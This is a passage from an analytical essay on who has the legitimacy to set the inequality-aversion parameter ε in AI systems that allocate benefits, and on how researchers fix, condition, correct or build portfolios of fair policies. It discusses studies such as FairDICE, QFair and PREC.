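Gabriel looks instead for principles that people could all endorse despite their differences. He treats people as free and equal and asks what they might reasonably agree on for one limited subject, such as AI. They can agree for different reasons. One person may support human rights because she thinks life is sacred, and another because they promote welfare. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus, and people who live under one are not simply subject to someone else's values. Abiri reports a related demand from the philosopher Seth Lazar, who writes about automated systems that largely determine what people may know, what they may have and what options are open to them. Lazar holds that those who design and deploy such systems owe the public an explanation good enough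 for a reasonable person to judge whether they govern her legitimately.

Requiring reasons that everyone could accept can rule out some values of ε. A negative ε would be hard to justify to the person on 3, and an ε of 50 would be about as hard to justify to a large majority who would give up most of what they have so that one person could gain a trifle. But the requirement doesn't obviously favour 1.4 over 1.25. Gabriel himself warns that people may all endorse "fairness" and still disagree about whether it covers only procedures or also who ends up with what. He also thinks talk of a consensus on AI may be premature. In the survey of 84 ethics documents he cites, private companies had written the largest share, and regions such as Africa and Central Asia had little part in the debate.

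A third group of arguments rests on the premise that whoever would choose best should choose. One argument for the public is that people plausibly know their own interests better than experts do. Another is Condorcet's jury theorem, which concerns majority votes on questions that have a correct answer. If each voter is right 55 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84 per cent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 is almost always right. Steingrüber and Baum point out that real voters are rarely independent, that the theorem could also support choosing by a panel of experts, and that it assumes a correct answer exists, which the disagreement puts in doubt.

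The appeal to results has a worse problem for ε, because nobody can rank the results without already having a value for it. A record of good results can show who forecasts incomes well or builds a system that does what its sponsor asked for, but not who should set the weight by which everyone judges the results.

The last candidate is consent. Steingrüber and Baum argue that if your AI assistant refuses to buy meat, its developer coerces you only when you can't easily use another assistant or do the shopping yourself. Otherwise you are no worse off than a customer in a vegan supermarket. On this view, no one needs a mandate as long as several systems with different values compete and people can switch between them, and policy should mainly prevent monopolies.

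For many uses of a personal assistant that is persuasive, but ε governs trade-offs between people. The user can leave the system, but the colleagues on her holiday rota never chose it. Letting people leave can also prevent sharing. If the two people who get 9 under policy A can leave a scheme that would put them on 6, they will, and the person on 3 will have nobody left to share with. Consent can therefore entitle a developer to set ε only where everyone the value affects could refuse without much loss. A benefits office or a dominant platform can't meet that condition, so democratic authorisation seems indispensable there, with shared reasons limiting the values it may choose. Steingrüber and Baum also end with a mixture of expert judgement, public input and safeguards against monopoly, though they leave open how to divide the work.

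### What people accept when an algorithm divides their money

A developer might hope to avoid this question by showing that people are content to let an algorithm decide. Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by robots*, tested something close to that in an online experiment with 212 participants from a Hamburg subject pool, 98 per cent of them students. Players earned tokens from a coin toss, from counting zeros in a grid, and from a short intelligence puzzle, which stood for luck, effort and talent. Pairs of players then chose who would redistribute their joint earnings: an uninvolved person told to make a fair decision, or an algorithm based on the judgements of several hundred people. If the two players disagreed, chance decided whose choice counted.

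Players chose the algorithm over a human decision-maker in 63 to 64 per cent of 1,152 choices. The researchers had expected it to appeal mainly because it was impartial, so in one version they revealed which of two paintings each player and the human decision-maker preferred. Even a difference that trivial can make people favour their own group, but revealing it hardly changed the share who chose the algorithm.

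Afterwards, players rated each decision for satisfaction and fairness on seven-point scales. Human decisions scored about a quarter of a point higher on both, after controlling for what was decided. Losing tokens overall cut the fairness rating by about 0.9 points. The largest drop, nearly 1.4 points, came when a decision fitted none of the recognised fairness principles, such as equal shares or rewards for effort. Players were much more forgiving of a decision that followed a principle other than their own.

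The algorithm made such unprincipled decisions 13 per cent of the time, against 3 per cent for the humans, because it drew each decision at random from the answers of 506 survey respondents. Where one player had 100 effort tokens and the other none, about 76 per cent of respondents had left the tokens alone and 22 per cent had split them, so the algorithm chose each option with the same probability. It drew separately for luck, effort and talent, so it could combine one respondent's idea of fairness with another's. A developer who blends many people's views case by case runs the same risk. A single ε applied to every case would at least be consistent, though it could not reward effort.

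None of this gives the algorithm's designer a right to decide. Players preferred the algorithm beforehand but liked its decisions less afterwards, so anyone who relies on their acceptance has to say which response counts. They chose between a person and a program, but they didn't choose who would write the program. Their ratings also followed their own gains and losses, so policy A would rate well simply because two of its three recipients get 9. *Worse Than Human?* (2022) reports that consumers' liking for algorithmic decisions depends strongly on cost, speed and accuracy, which are good reasons to like a service but are irrelevant to who may run it. People can also go along with an arrangement because they don't know it exists.

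Acceptance still has practical value. Abiri notes that compliance and lasting policy depend on it, and that even a system that performs well can provoke a revolt if the public doesn't recognise anyone's authority to run it. Widespread objection is a reason to look again at who decided and how.

### Five tests

The accounts of legitimacy differ on where the right to decide comes from, but together they suggest five questions for anyone who sets ε. The answers matter more when the stakes are higher and when it is harder to leave.

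1. Who authorised the choice? A good answer names a person or body and the source of its right, such as a statute, a vote, or the consent of people who could have refused. Careful procedure can't make up for a missing answer, as the example of the Oversight Board shows.

2. Has the chooser published the value, with reasons? The outcome measure has to be public too, since its zero point affects what any ε does. Where it isn't feasible to explain every decision, Abiri would accept stable, plainly written principles for the whole system, with short letters of explanation for decisions that have serious consequences.

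3. Can affected people contest it? An appeal that only rechecks a claimant's income never reaches ε. Abiri asks for impartial review with published deadlines and with remedies that can correct the rule as well as the individual outcome. The reviewer also needs access to many cases, not just the claimant's.

4. Who can revise it? *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) calls for systems that people can correct and re-align as their understanding of their own values changes. That takes technical means as well as authority. A ministry may have every right to change a value that its supplier fixed in training, and no way to do it.

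5. Who bears the consequences? If ε is too low, the person on 3 pays for the mistake, whoever made it. Accountability requires that the chooser also has something to lose, such as an office, a contract or a claim for damages, and that someone else has the power to take it away.

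## Should the developer fix one value in training?

A developer could write one value of ε into the training objective and give every customer the same system. Two claimants in the same position would then get the same treatment whichever office handled their cases, and an auditor would have a single objective to examine. If a decision went wrong, the developer could not claim that someone else had chosen the value, as each party can when a default is undocumented.

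Fixing ε early also removes the temptation to adjust it for a preferred result. Once the cases are in, whoever can change ε can work out which claimants each value favours. An employment service that reports total placements to its minister, for instance, could lower ε to raise that total shortly before the figures are due.

But a promise to keep ε fixed protects people only if it also covers how the system measures outcomes. In *GTAlign* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model writes out a table of payoffs for itself and the user before it answers. The provider can stop it at that point, reduce the user's payoffs to reflect the price of a long answer, and let it continue. In the paper's example, this turns a clarifying question into a direct answer without retraining, while the rule that combines the two parties' payoffs stays at ε = 1. Zhu and colleagues present the technique as an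 open way to adapt to a new pricing policy, but a provider with worse motives could use it too.

### One model, many users

The developer has a better claim to fix the value when the affected people are the users of one model, because no single user can set the trade-off among them. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) analyses such a case, in which an AI tool decides how many questions to ask its user and how to guess the answers to those it doesn't ask.

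In the model, each user wants an output with a certain set of yes-or-no features, such as the stops on a holiday itinerary. Users fall into two groups with opposite tastes, and each user differs from her group on any one feature with a fixed probability, the noise rate. The tool knows how large the groups are but not which one the user belongs to. Her utility is the number of features that the tool guesses correctly without asking, so a question lowers her utility as much as a wrong guess does.

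Suppose there are ten features, nine users in ten belong to the larger group, and the noise rate is 10 per cent. At ε = 0 the tool should ask no questions and give everyone the majority's output, for an average utility of 8.2. Asking one question would lower the average to about 7.4. But with no questions, a majority user gets 9 features right on average and a minority user gets only 1.

Raising ε changes both the tool's output and the number of questions it asks. The tool starts to mix features that suit each group, so fewer users get an output that is wrong throughout. When the groups are equal in size and the noise rate is low, the best number of questions rises at first, because users' answers help the tool avoid bad mismatches, but past some value of ε it falls again, eventually to zero. Whatever the tool produces, some possible user wants the exact opposite, and at ε = infinity the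 tool can only choose the output whose opposite is least likely to be wanted. Asking about every feature would make all users equal, but each would get a utility of zero.

That last result reverses when questions burden users less. Park and colleagues used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi to simulate a tool that had to work out each person's top two. They counted each question as 0.3 of a wrong guess. The best number of questions was 4 at ε = 0, 9 at ε = 5 and all 10 at ε = 10. Someone who answers all ten still has a utility of 7, so asking every question now protects the worst-off user. A developer who fixes a high ε could end up with a tool that asks nothing or one that asks everything, depending on the weight given to the user's time. Park and colleagues concede that the burden of a question differs between users, though their model treats it as the same for all.

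A user can tell the tool to ask her fewer questions, but she can't weigh the time she saves against a stranger's bad itinerary. She also may not know that her tastes are unusual, especially if she has never visited the city. Somebody who can see the whole population therefore has to set the default. The developer could do this, but so could a public body or a deployer with many users. The argument doesn't extend to people outside the conversation, such as the colleagues on a manager's holiday rota.

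### The reasons designers give

Zhu and colleagues have already fixed ε at 1 by using a square-root formula, and they give two main reasons. The score falls to zero if either party's welfare does, so training has to account for both. A gain also adds more to the score when it goes to the worse-off party, which steers training towards helping that party. These would be ethical reasons if both parties were people, but they don't single out ε = 1. The first applies to any ε of 1 or more and the second to any ε above 0, so together they rule out values below 1 but support 1, 1.4 and 2 equally. The remaining reason to choose 1 is mathematical convenience, because it gives a simple formula.

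In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) fix the value mainly to protect individuals. They want AI systems to increase people's power, which they measure, roughly, by the number of goals a person can attain. Their rule for combining people amounts to ε = 2 on that number. Each person gets a penalty of 1 divided by the number of attainable goals, and the system tries to keep the sum of the penalties low. Reducing someone from two attainable goals to one raises her penalty from 1/2 to 1. Adding goals for another person who already has two or more always lowers that person's penalty by less than 1/2, so no such benefit to one person can justify leaving someone else with only one goal.

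Any ε below 2 would fail to give this protection, which is an ethical reason to set ε to at least 2. But this reasoning compares one person with only one other. If two other people each go from two options to five, their penalties fall by 0.6 in total, and the rule takes the last choice away. In a later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) prove a general result that, translated into ε, guarantees protection against gains to as many as 2^(ε − 1) − 1 other people who start with two options each. Protection against three others takes ε = 3, and protection against a million takes about 21. Heitzig and Potham defend such strong aversion by appealing to minimal individual rights. But a right that lapses once enough other people stand to gain is weak, and a designer who wants a guarantee that holds however many people gain would do better with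 a floor like the one Wojtowicz and colleagues describe.

The later paper leaves the value open and derives only a lower limit: ε, applied to the number of attainable goals, must exceed 1. This follows from one of its axioms, that adding an all-powerful person to the population must not change the total. If ε were 1 or below, that person's contribution would outweigh everyone else's. Heitzig and Potham admit that some of their axioms may seem extreme, particularly in how much inequality aversion they require.

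They also acknowledge making some choices for convenience. In the earlier paper they call their use of a logarithm to express one person's power "somewhat arbitrary", and in the later one they note that a particular value for aversion to uncertainty lets them compute the objective step by step. A developer who publishes an ε should likewise say whether it was chosen for convenience, because the person on 3 has no reason to accept a value that merely makes the calculation easier. Designers should also test a constant on the conflict it is meant to settle. Heitzig and Potham's only simulation in the 2025 paper had one robot opening a door for one person, so it involved no trade-off between different people's power.

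### Does any constant fit?

Medical triage is a reason to doubt that one constant suits every situation. Hospitals normally tend to give priority to the sickest patients, but under crisis standards for disasters they are meant to favour those most likely to survive. In *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026) construct rules that shift in this way as society's overall welfare changes.

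A power mean can't become more or less averse to inequality as outcomes grow or shrink, because its ranking stays the same when everyone's outcomes change by the same factor. Echenique and colleagues keep only half of that condition. Under their axiom of increasing inequality aversion, a society that prefers an unequal outcome to one in which everybody has the same amount must keep that preference when both outcomes shrink in proportion, but may reverse it when both grow. Inequality that is acceptable in good times must therefore be acceptable in bad times, but not necessarily the reverse.

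They add four other axioms:

- Monotonicity: if everyone gains, the outcome ranks higher.
- Continuity: the ranking has no sudden jumps.
- Convexity: if two outcomes each beat an equal one, so does any blend of the two.
- Mixing invariance: if an unequal outcome is exactly as good as an equal one, so is any blend of the two.

A ranking provably meets all five axioms exactly when it scores each outcome by the least favourable weighted average of people's welfare, taken over a set of possible weightings. The ranking is utilitarian if the set contains only equal weights, and egalitarian if it contains every possible weighting. The set grows as welfare rises.

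This makes the definition circular, because welfare determines the weights and the weights determine welfare. Echenique and colleagues show how a cruder rule can fail as a result. Suppose two patients have survival chances of 10 and 50 per cent, and the only ventilator would double either one's chance. A planner decides to be utilitarian if welfare is below 40 per cent and egalitarian otherwise. A utilitarian planner treats the stronger patient, which raises the average chance to 55 per cent, so the rule says the planner should have been egalitarian. But an egalitarian planner treats the weaker patient and measures welfare by the lowest chance, which is then 20 per cent, so the rule says the planner should have been utilitarian. Echenique and colleagues avoid the contradiction by requiring the final score to match the welfare level that selected the weights.

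In their simplest version, the score v equals (1 − v) times the average plus v times the lowest outcome, so v = average / (1 + average − lowest). The table applies this formula to 100 patients and 50 ventilators. Without a ventilator, frail patients have a 10 per cent chance of survival and strong patients have a 50 per cent chance. A ventilator doubles either chance.

| Frail patients | Who comes first | Expected survivors | Lowest chance | Score |
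|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Frail | 67 | 20% | 0.456 |
| 10 | Strong | 71 | 10% | 0.441 |
| 30 | Frail | 51 | 20% | 0.389 |
| 30 | Strong | 63 | 10% | 0.412 |

The rule puts the frail first when there are 10 of them and the strong first when there are 30. No finite, fixed ε can produce that switch. Because a ventilator doubles anyone's chance, a power mean favours the strong if ε is below 1 and the frail if it is above 1, however scarce the ventilators are.

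Once frail patients outnumber ventilators, the simple version always puts strong patients first. At least one frail patient must then go untreated, so the lowest chance stays at 10 per cent whatever the hospital does, and treating other frail patients raises the score only through its small effect on the average. A doctor who accepts crisis standards could still object to this.

Governments have also done the opposite, giving the worst off more priority in hard times. During the Asian financial crisis of 1997, Indonesia directed scholarships to its poorest students. Echenique and colleagues cover such cases with the mirror-image axiom, decreasing inequality aversion. In their example, someone might prefer two people on $50,000 each to one on $95,000 and one on $25,000, because $25,000 is close to poverty. If all the incomes double, the same person might prefer $190,000 and $50,000 to $100,000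 each. No fixed ε can represent both preferences.

A developer could still use training to fix a rule for how inequality aversion varies, and that rule would be as uniform and as open to audit as a constant. But one general-purpose model might serve both an intensive care unit, where aversion should fall in a crisis, and a school system, where it should rise. The developer would have to choose whether aversion rises or falls in each use, and how fast, which gives people who can't agree on a single value more to disagree about.

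### When does the value make a difference?

All of this would matter less if changing ε barely changed the finished system. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that seems at first to show little change. A small language model guesses which of two answers each person would prefer, and the developer can replace 20 per cent of these guesses with the person's real choice. Ding and colleagues score each person by how accurately the resulting labels represent her. They choose which guesses to replace by maximising a welfare function of those scores, with one setting for ε and another for the extra weight of a designated group. They then train the model on the labels and test how well it predicts new choices.

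Ding and colleagues compared four combinations of these settings on two of their data sets. For people covered by the training data, the average score, the score of the lowest tenth and the score of the designated group each varied by at most 0.13 percentage points across the four combinations. On the same data, their method of choosing labels beat random choice by at least 0.37 points.

The effect is probably small partly because these people started out almost equal. In the African data set, the average score before any purchase was about 0.82, and the lowest tenth averaged 0.77. The formula also adds 0.5 to every score, which brings the ratio between the two even closer to 1. Even at ε = 6, someone in the lowest tenth counts only about 1.25 times as much as an average person. In a survey of opinions from the American Midwest, where those two averages were 0.43 and 0.24, the factor is about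 3.9 at the same ε.

Results from the label-choosing stage fit this explanation. When Ding and colleagues moved from ε = 0 with equal weights to ε = 6 with double weight for the designated group, the lowest tenth's score on the survey data rose by 0.9 to 3.3 points across four American regions. An idealised version that had everyone's answers in advance raised it by 15 to 19 points, with no loss in the average. So the setting can matter a great deal when people's positions differ widely and the system has enough information to act on those differences. Ding and colleagues did not train models on the survey labels, so they can't say how much of that gain would have survived training.

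The choice of which group to favour had a much larger effect than ε in the main data sets. Doubling the designated group's weight at ε = 0 raised the quality of its labels by 9 to 10 points. Raising ε from 0 to 6 with equal weights improved the lowest tenth's labels by less than 0.3 points. A developer who publishes ε but not the group weights may be disclosing the less important number.

The 0.13-point result does show that a value's effect can fade between the stage where a developer applies it and the finished model. Ding and colleagues used ε only to choose labels and left it out of the training objective. An auditor should therefore treat "we trained with ε = 1.4" as a claim to test against the system's behaviour. But the result gives little guidance about systems that hand out money or treatment. The study used profiles with synthetic preferences, and nobody received anything. Prediction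 scores also change gradually, whereas the choice between policies A and B switches at a threshold.

### Can a private developer pass the tests?

A private developer can pass the publication test more easily than the other four tests of legitimacy. But readers would need to know any group weights, how much the developer values a user's time, and the stage of training at which ε applies, as well as ε itself and the outcome measure.

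Authorisation is much harder to establish, because a developer's contracts are usually with deployers, and a benefits claimant has agreed to nothing. Consent is more plausible for a trade-off among users, as in Park and colleagues' study, because a dissatisfied user can switch to another tool, and a rival could build one for the minority's tastes. But users who don't know that their tastes are unusual will probably stay with the popular tool, so their continued use is weak evidence of consent.

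A single published value gives affected people something definite to contest. The company still decides whether to hear a complaint unless a law or contract requires it to, and a reviewer would need case records that the deployers hold.

Fixing the value in training does worst on ease of revision. An employment service cannot lower ε before its figures are due, but for the same reason a court or a ministry cannot raise it unless a contract obliges the developer to retrain the model on request.

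The developer is at least easy to identify when someone has to be held responsible. It can lose customers, but its customers are the deployers, who may be happy with a value that leaves one person on 3. That person could hold the developer to account only if she had a claim for damages or a regulator acting for her.

A developer can therefore reasonably fix ε for trade-offs among its own users, if they know about the value and can easily leave. For a hospital or a benefits office, the developer should build in a value chosen by a body with authority over the allocation, and then show that the trained system follows it.

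## Can one trained system serve every value?

A ministry that wants a different ε from the one the developer fixed in training has to ask for a new system. The developer could avoid this by training a model that takes ε as an input, by adding a component that corrects a finished model's decisions, or by training several policies and letting someone else pick one. Each approach postpones the choice of ε until after training, but the developer still decides how much choice remains.

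### Training with ε as an input

A parameter-conditioned model learns how to act at many values of ε at once. Its training repeats five steps:

1. Draw a value of ε at random from a chosen range, such as 0 to 5.
2. Give the model this value along with the state, meaning the information it would see anyway, such as which members of a health programme have stopped listening to its messages.
3. Let the model act until the run ends, and record what each person received.
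4. Combine the outcomes into one score, using the power mean at the drawn value of ε.
5. Adjust the model so that, at values near this one, it becomes more likely to repeat decisions that led to high scores.

After training, someone can set the parameter to 1.4 and get the decisions the model has learned for that value. Training needn't have included exactly 1.4, because the model can interpolate from nearby values. But if the training values went no higher than 5, there is no reason to expect sensible decisions at 20.

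*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar loop to learn several rewards from teachers who compare short clips of a simulated robot. Each comparison shows only how the rewards add up under one set of weights, so repeating the same weights would leave other combinations undetermined. The researchers therefore vary the weights slightly around the teacher's own for each question and ask which clip is better under the new weights. Similarly, a developer who drew ε mostly between 0 and 1 could sell a model that accepts values up to 5 but works properly only at the low end.

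Most earlier work fixes the welfare function, as Kim, Moondra and colleagues note. Some models have an adjustable input, but it is often a list of weights, one for each objective. *FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares its method with three such models. LEMUR's final stage also uses weights, but it trains a separate policy for each list and lets each stakeholder select one. None of these three papers proposes a model that takes ε itself as an input, so their results are only indirect evidence of how well the five steps would work.

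Weights are also harder to set than ε. In steps of 10 per cent, there are 11 ways to divide the weight between two groups and 352,716 ways to divide it among twelve. Whoever sets the weights must guess how well off each group will end up, whereas with ε, any group that falls behind automatically gets more weight.

### Why a power mean is harder to train on than a weighted sum

Under a weighted sum, a model can learn what a decision is worth without a record of who received what earlier, because the contributions add up. That record matters under a power mean, because the worth of a unit depends on how much its recipient already has.

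*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two recipients and one last unit to give. If the recipients have 10 and 2 so far, the unit should go to the second, and if they have 2 and 10, to the first. The paper uses a different welfare function, but any positive ε gives the same answer. The current state is the same in both cases, so a model given only that state must get one of them wrong.

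One remedy is to add everyone's running total to the state. After each decision, the model receives a reward equal to the rise in the welfare score. These rises add up to the final score, so ordinary training methods work again. However, the model must track an extra number for each person or group.

This remedy scores each run separately. Averaging each person's outcomes across runs first can change the policy as well as the score. In the earlier lottery, which gives one of two people 9 and the other 1, the score at ε = 1 was 3 when each run was scored separately and 5 when outcomes were averaged first. Suppose the allocator can decide who gets the 9, or give both people 4. It should always give both people 4 if runs are scored separately, but alternate who gets the 9 if outcomes are averaged first.

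In this example, a weighted sum never picks the option that gives each person 4. If the two weights add up to 1, that option scores 4, while one of the unequal options always scores at least 5. So even a model that accepts any list of weights can't make the choice that suits ε = 1 for people who face the decision only once.

A contract that sets ε = 1 therefore also needs to specify whether to average across runs before or after computing the score. Researchers can mix up the two orders. Siddique and colleagues argue that only averaging first properly guarantees fair treatment, but their own proof uses the score computed run by run.

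### The weights hidden in a fair objective

FairDICE averages outcomes before calculating welfare. It learns from a fixed set of past decisions, which is useful where trial and error on real people would be dangerous. For a given ε, it searches for the policy with the highest welfare and finds a matching set of weights in the process.

At the best policy, each person's weight is the extra welfare from giving them one more unit. For the power-mean family, the weight is proportional to 1/k^ε, where k is the person's average outcome. Every fair objective therefore corresponds to a weighted sum of people's outcomes, but nobody knows the weights until they have solved the problem.

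Even the right weights may not recover the fair policy. In the FairDICE paper's example, one action gives two people 1 and 4, and another gives them 3 and 1. At ε = 1, the best policy takes the first action 58 per cent of the time, which gives the two people 1.83 and 2.75 on average. The implied weights are about 0.545 and 0.364. But under those weights, both actions score exactly 2, and so does any mixture of them. A system that maximised the weighted sum could therefore always take the first action, which would leave the first person with 1.

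FairDICE removes such ties by penalizing departures from the stored decisions. The researchers prove that, with this penalty, the fair objective and the weighted sum have the same unique solution.

The penalty also changes the effect of a given ε. Suppose that 70 per cent of the stored decisions in this example used the first action. With the penalty strength the researchers chose, FairDICE at ε = 1 then takes the first action 66 per cent of the time. Without a penalty, that mixture would be the best one at an ε of about 0.7. A ministry that set ε to 1 would in effect get 0.7, because past decisions favoured the second person.

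The researchers tested FairDICE in a simulated maze with three goals, each standing for one objective, using 300 runs by an agent that moved at random. With ε = 0, the policy favoured the nearest goal. With ε = 1, it earned about 95 per cent as much total reward, and Jain's fairness index, which is 1 when all objectives do equally well, rose from 0.50 to 0.996.

Tests on five simulated robots, each with two objectives such as speed and energy use, compared FairDICE with models that take weights as an input. Each of those models was run with 30 weight settings. FairDICE matched or beat their best results on Nash welfare without any such search. It also did well on a task with three objectives, where the other models were run with 50 sampled weight settings.

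These objectives are features of a robot's movement, so the tests show that the optimisation works but give no evidence about allocations between people. According to the paper, performance also depends on the quality of the stored data and the strength of the penalty. With FairDICE, a developer doesn't have to search for weights but still has to run training again for each new ε.

### Correcting a finished policy

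Siddique and colleagues leave the original policy unchanged and add a second model, QFair, which uses the state and the running totals to estimate how much each possible action would contribute to welfare. To choose an action, the system multiplies each action's original probability by e^(λs), where s is the action's welfare score and λ is the strength of the correction, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

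At λ = 0, the original policy is unchanged. Suppose it takes one action 90 per cent of the time and a fairer one 10 per cent of the time. The fairer action's share rises to about 45 per cent at λ = 1 and 86 per cent at λ = 2. An action that the original policy never takes still has zero probability, however high λ is.

Someone could change λ while the system is in use, but λ is not ε. It sets how strongly the system pushes towards the one welfare function that QFair learns in advance. This function, of a type related to the Gini coefficient, ranks people from worst off to best off and gives less weight to those who are better off. Because the weights depend only on rank, the worst-off person gets the same weight whether she is slightly behind or destitute. A different idea of fairness requires training a new QFair. In the experiments, training QFair took 500,000 steps, half as many as training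 the original policy.

The system also standardises the welfare scores across the available actions. With only two actions, one always gets −1 and the other +1, so the scores influence the choice equally whether it affects someone's welfare a great deal or hardly at all. This makes the method numerically stable, but it discards how much welfare is at stake, which an inequality-averse rule is supposed to weigh.

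Siddique and colleagues tested the method in three simulations. In a wildlife model with sea otters and the abalone they eat, the corrected policies gave the most balanced populations and the highest minimum population. The other two simulations had more objectives and less encouraging results. The table shows these results for PPO, one of the study's three standard training methods.

| Simulation | Policy | Total reward | Lowest objective | Highest objective |
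|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvesting four crops | Original | 700 | 0.01 | 700 |
| | Corrected | 804 | 0.03 | 724 |
| | Trained for fairness | 483 | 52 | 203 |
| Collecting three resources | Original | 290 | 0.03 | 263 |
| | Corrected | 296 | 0.22 | 208 |
| | Trained for fairness | 280 | 57 | 146 |

The correction spread rewards more evenly among the better-served objectives but left the lowest one with almost nothing. QFair learns mainly from the original policy's own behaviour, with some random actions mixed in, so its training data probably included too few examples of the neglected crop doing well. The correction also raised the total harvest by 15 per cent, although the original policy was meant only to maximise that total. Some of the improvement may therefore come from fixing a poor policy.

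Retraining doesn't always work either. With A2C, another of the three methods, the policy trained for fairness also left the lowest crop at zero. But where retraining did work, it helped the worst-off objective in a way the correction didn't.

Siddique and colleagues prove that a policy's welfare is at least its total reward multiplied by the smallest rank weight. This "welfare floor" doesn't protect the person at the bottom, because a policy that gives everything to one person and nothing to anyone else meets it exactly.

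### A small menu of policies

Kim, Moondra and colleagues avoid both retraining and correction by preparing a portfolio of policies in advance. A policy is "good enough" for a given ε if its score is at least α times the best score any available policy achieves at that ε, where α is an approximation factor between 0 and 1. The portfolio must contain a good enough policy for every ε from 0 to infinity.

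Their algorithm begins near the egalitarian end, at

ε₀ = 1 + ln N / ln(1/α),

where N is the number of people or groups. For three people and α = 0.9, this is about 11.4. At that value, the power mean can exceed the lowest outcome by at most a factor of 1/α. The best policy for ε₀ is therefore good enough for every higher value, and the algorithm puts it on the menu.

The algorithm then works down towards ε = 0, using the fact that neither a policy's score nor the best available score falls as ε decreases. Suppose a policy's score at ε = 3 is at least α times the best score at ε = 1. At ε = 2, the policy scores at least as much as it did at 3, and the best score is no higher than it is at 1. The same holds at every value between 1 and 3, so comparing the policy's score at 3 with the best score at 1 shows that the policy is good enough across the whole interval.

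A line search finds how far down each policy can reach:

1. Set the near end of the interval at the current ε and the far end at 0.
2. Stop if the policy's score at the near end is at least α times the best score at the far end.
3. Otherwise, find the best score halfway between the two ends.
4. If the policy's score at the near end is at least √α times that halfway score, move the near end to the halfway point. If not, move the far end there.
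5. Return to step 2.

When the search stops, the far end becomes the next ε. The algorithm adds the best policy for that value to the menu and searches again, until the menu covers values down to 0. The √α in step 4 is a stricter test than α and speeds up the search without weakening the guarantee.

Suppose a policy C, which gives 8, 8 and 4, joins policies A (9, 9 and 3) and B (6 each) from the earlier example. With α = 0.9, the algorithm starts at ε = 11.4, where B is best. B scores 6 at every ε, but at ε = 0 A scores 7, and a policy needs at least 0.9 times that, or 6.3, to be good enough. B therefore can't cover the whole range. The algorithm next tries 5.7, 2.9, 1.4 and 0.7, and stops at 0.7, where A is best. A is good enough from there down to 0, so the finished menu contains A and B but not C.

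The proof also limits the number of policies. Let κ be the largest possible reward for one step divided by the smallest. Each time the algorithm moves to a new ε, except perhaps the last time, the best score rises by a factor of at least 1/√α. Over the whole range of ε, it can rise by a factor of at most κ. The number of policies is therefore at most on the order of ln κ / ln(1/α), regardless of how many people the system affects. With κ = 10 and α = 0.9, the limit is about 45 policies.

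### What the portfolio tests found

Kim, Moondra and colleagues tested the algorithm on three problems:

- A simulated taxi serves four routes on a six-by-six grid and can carry only one passenger at a time, so it may neglect the harder routes. The researchers scored each run separately.
- A simulated agency distributes aid to 12 clusters of neighbourhoods after a disaster. The clusters differ in income, population density and distance from infrastructure, and unmet need sometimes grows. Here the researchers averaged outcomes first and chose from 10,000 candidate policies.
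- ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit organisation, sends health information to mothers in weekly automated voice messages, and its health workers can phone only some of them each week. The researchers used data on 2,100 beneficiaries over 12 weeks, again averaging first. They had 200 candidate policies, each trained on a different reward function that a language-model tool had proposed.

The table scores each menu at the ε where it performed worst compared with the best candidate. A score of 0.97 means that the menu always contained a policy with at least 97 per cent of the best score. The comparison menus contain the same number of policies. The last column shows how many times the algorithm had to find the best policy for some ε.

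| Test | Policies on the menu | Portfolio | Best policies for random values of p | Random policies | Searches for a best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 44 |
| Taxi | 10 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 144 |
| Disaster aid | 3 | 0.937 | 0.892 | 0.591 | 19 |
| Disaster aid | 5 | 1.000 | 0.889 | 0.627 | 62 |
| Health calls | 3 | 0.982 | 0.929 | 0.589 | 15 |
| Health calls | 7 | 1.000 | 0.953 | 0.667 | 69 |

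Small menus therefore covered the range well, using far fewer resources than the proof's limit suggests. They did much better than policies from random values of p for the taxi, but only modestly better for the health calls, where three policies from random values already reached 0.929.

Up to 144 searches would take a lot of compute if each one required training a new policy. The researchers also offer a shortcut, without a guarantee, that needs only one search per policy on the menu. It begins with an ε near the egalitarian end and ε = 0, then repeatedly splits the interval that looks worst covered. With seven policies it reached 0.990 for the health calls, and with five it reached 0.921 for disaster aid.

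The guarantee for the main algorithm assumes that the algorithm can find the best policy exactly, which reinforcement learning often can't do. In the taxi test, a menu of eight policies built for α = 0.9 reached only 0.87. The proof also requires every reward to be positive, but the taxi gets 0 for moving and −10 for an invalid pick-up or drop-off.

To show what staff might see, the researchers built a menu for the health programme with α = 0.60. It contained three policies, and charts showed how much each would benefit people of different ages and levels of education compared with the programme's default policy. Staff could compare these effects without knowing what ε means. But the study only reanalysed existing data, so it doesn't show which policy health workers would choose or whether the charts would help them.

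An α of 0.60 is also a weak guarantee. If the outcomes were incomes, the best policy on the menu could be as bad, to the person choosing, as an equal society with 40 per cent less income. The three-policy menu in the table did much better, at 0.982, so staff should see the measured figure as well as the guaranteed one.

### A menu for types of user

A deployer may also want to offer only a few policies because it has to test each one. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of powered leg exoskeletons for medical use, which in the United States require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. Meeting those requirements separately for each wearer's policy would be a heavy burden. The paper's method, PREC, lets the deployer set the number of policies and divides users into that many groups.

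Each user labels a few dozen short clips of movement as good or bad. PREC assigns each user to whichever of several reward models best predicts their labels, retrains each model mainly on the labels of its assigned users, and repeats both steps. The retraining also gives a little weight to everyone else's labels, so that a model with few users doesn't overfit to them. PREC then trains one policy for each group of users.

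The researchers tested PREC on four simulated robots with 30 artificial users. With accurate labels, menus of three or five policies did better than one shared policy. They also did better than a separate policy for each user, because each user had supplied too few labels to train one well. This held for average welfare, the geometric mean of welfare and average welfare among the worst-off 30 per cent. The menus still mostly did better when the researchers altered 16 or 28 per cent of the labels.

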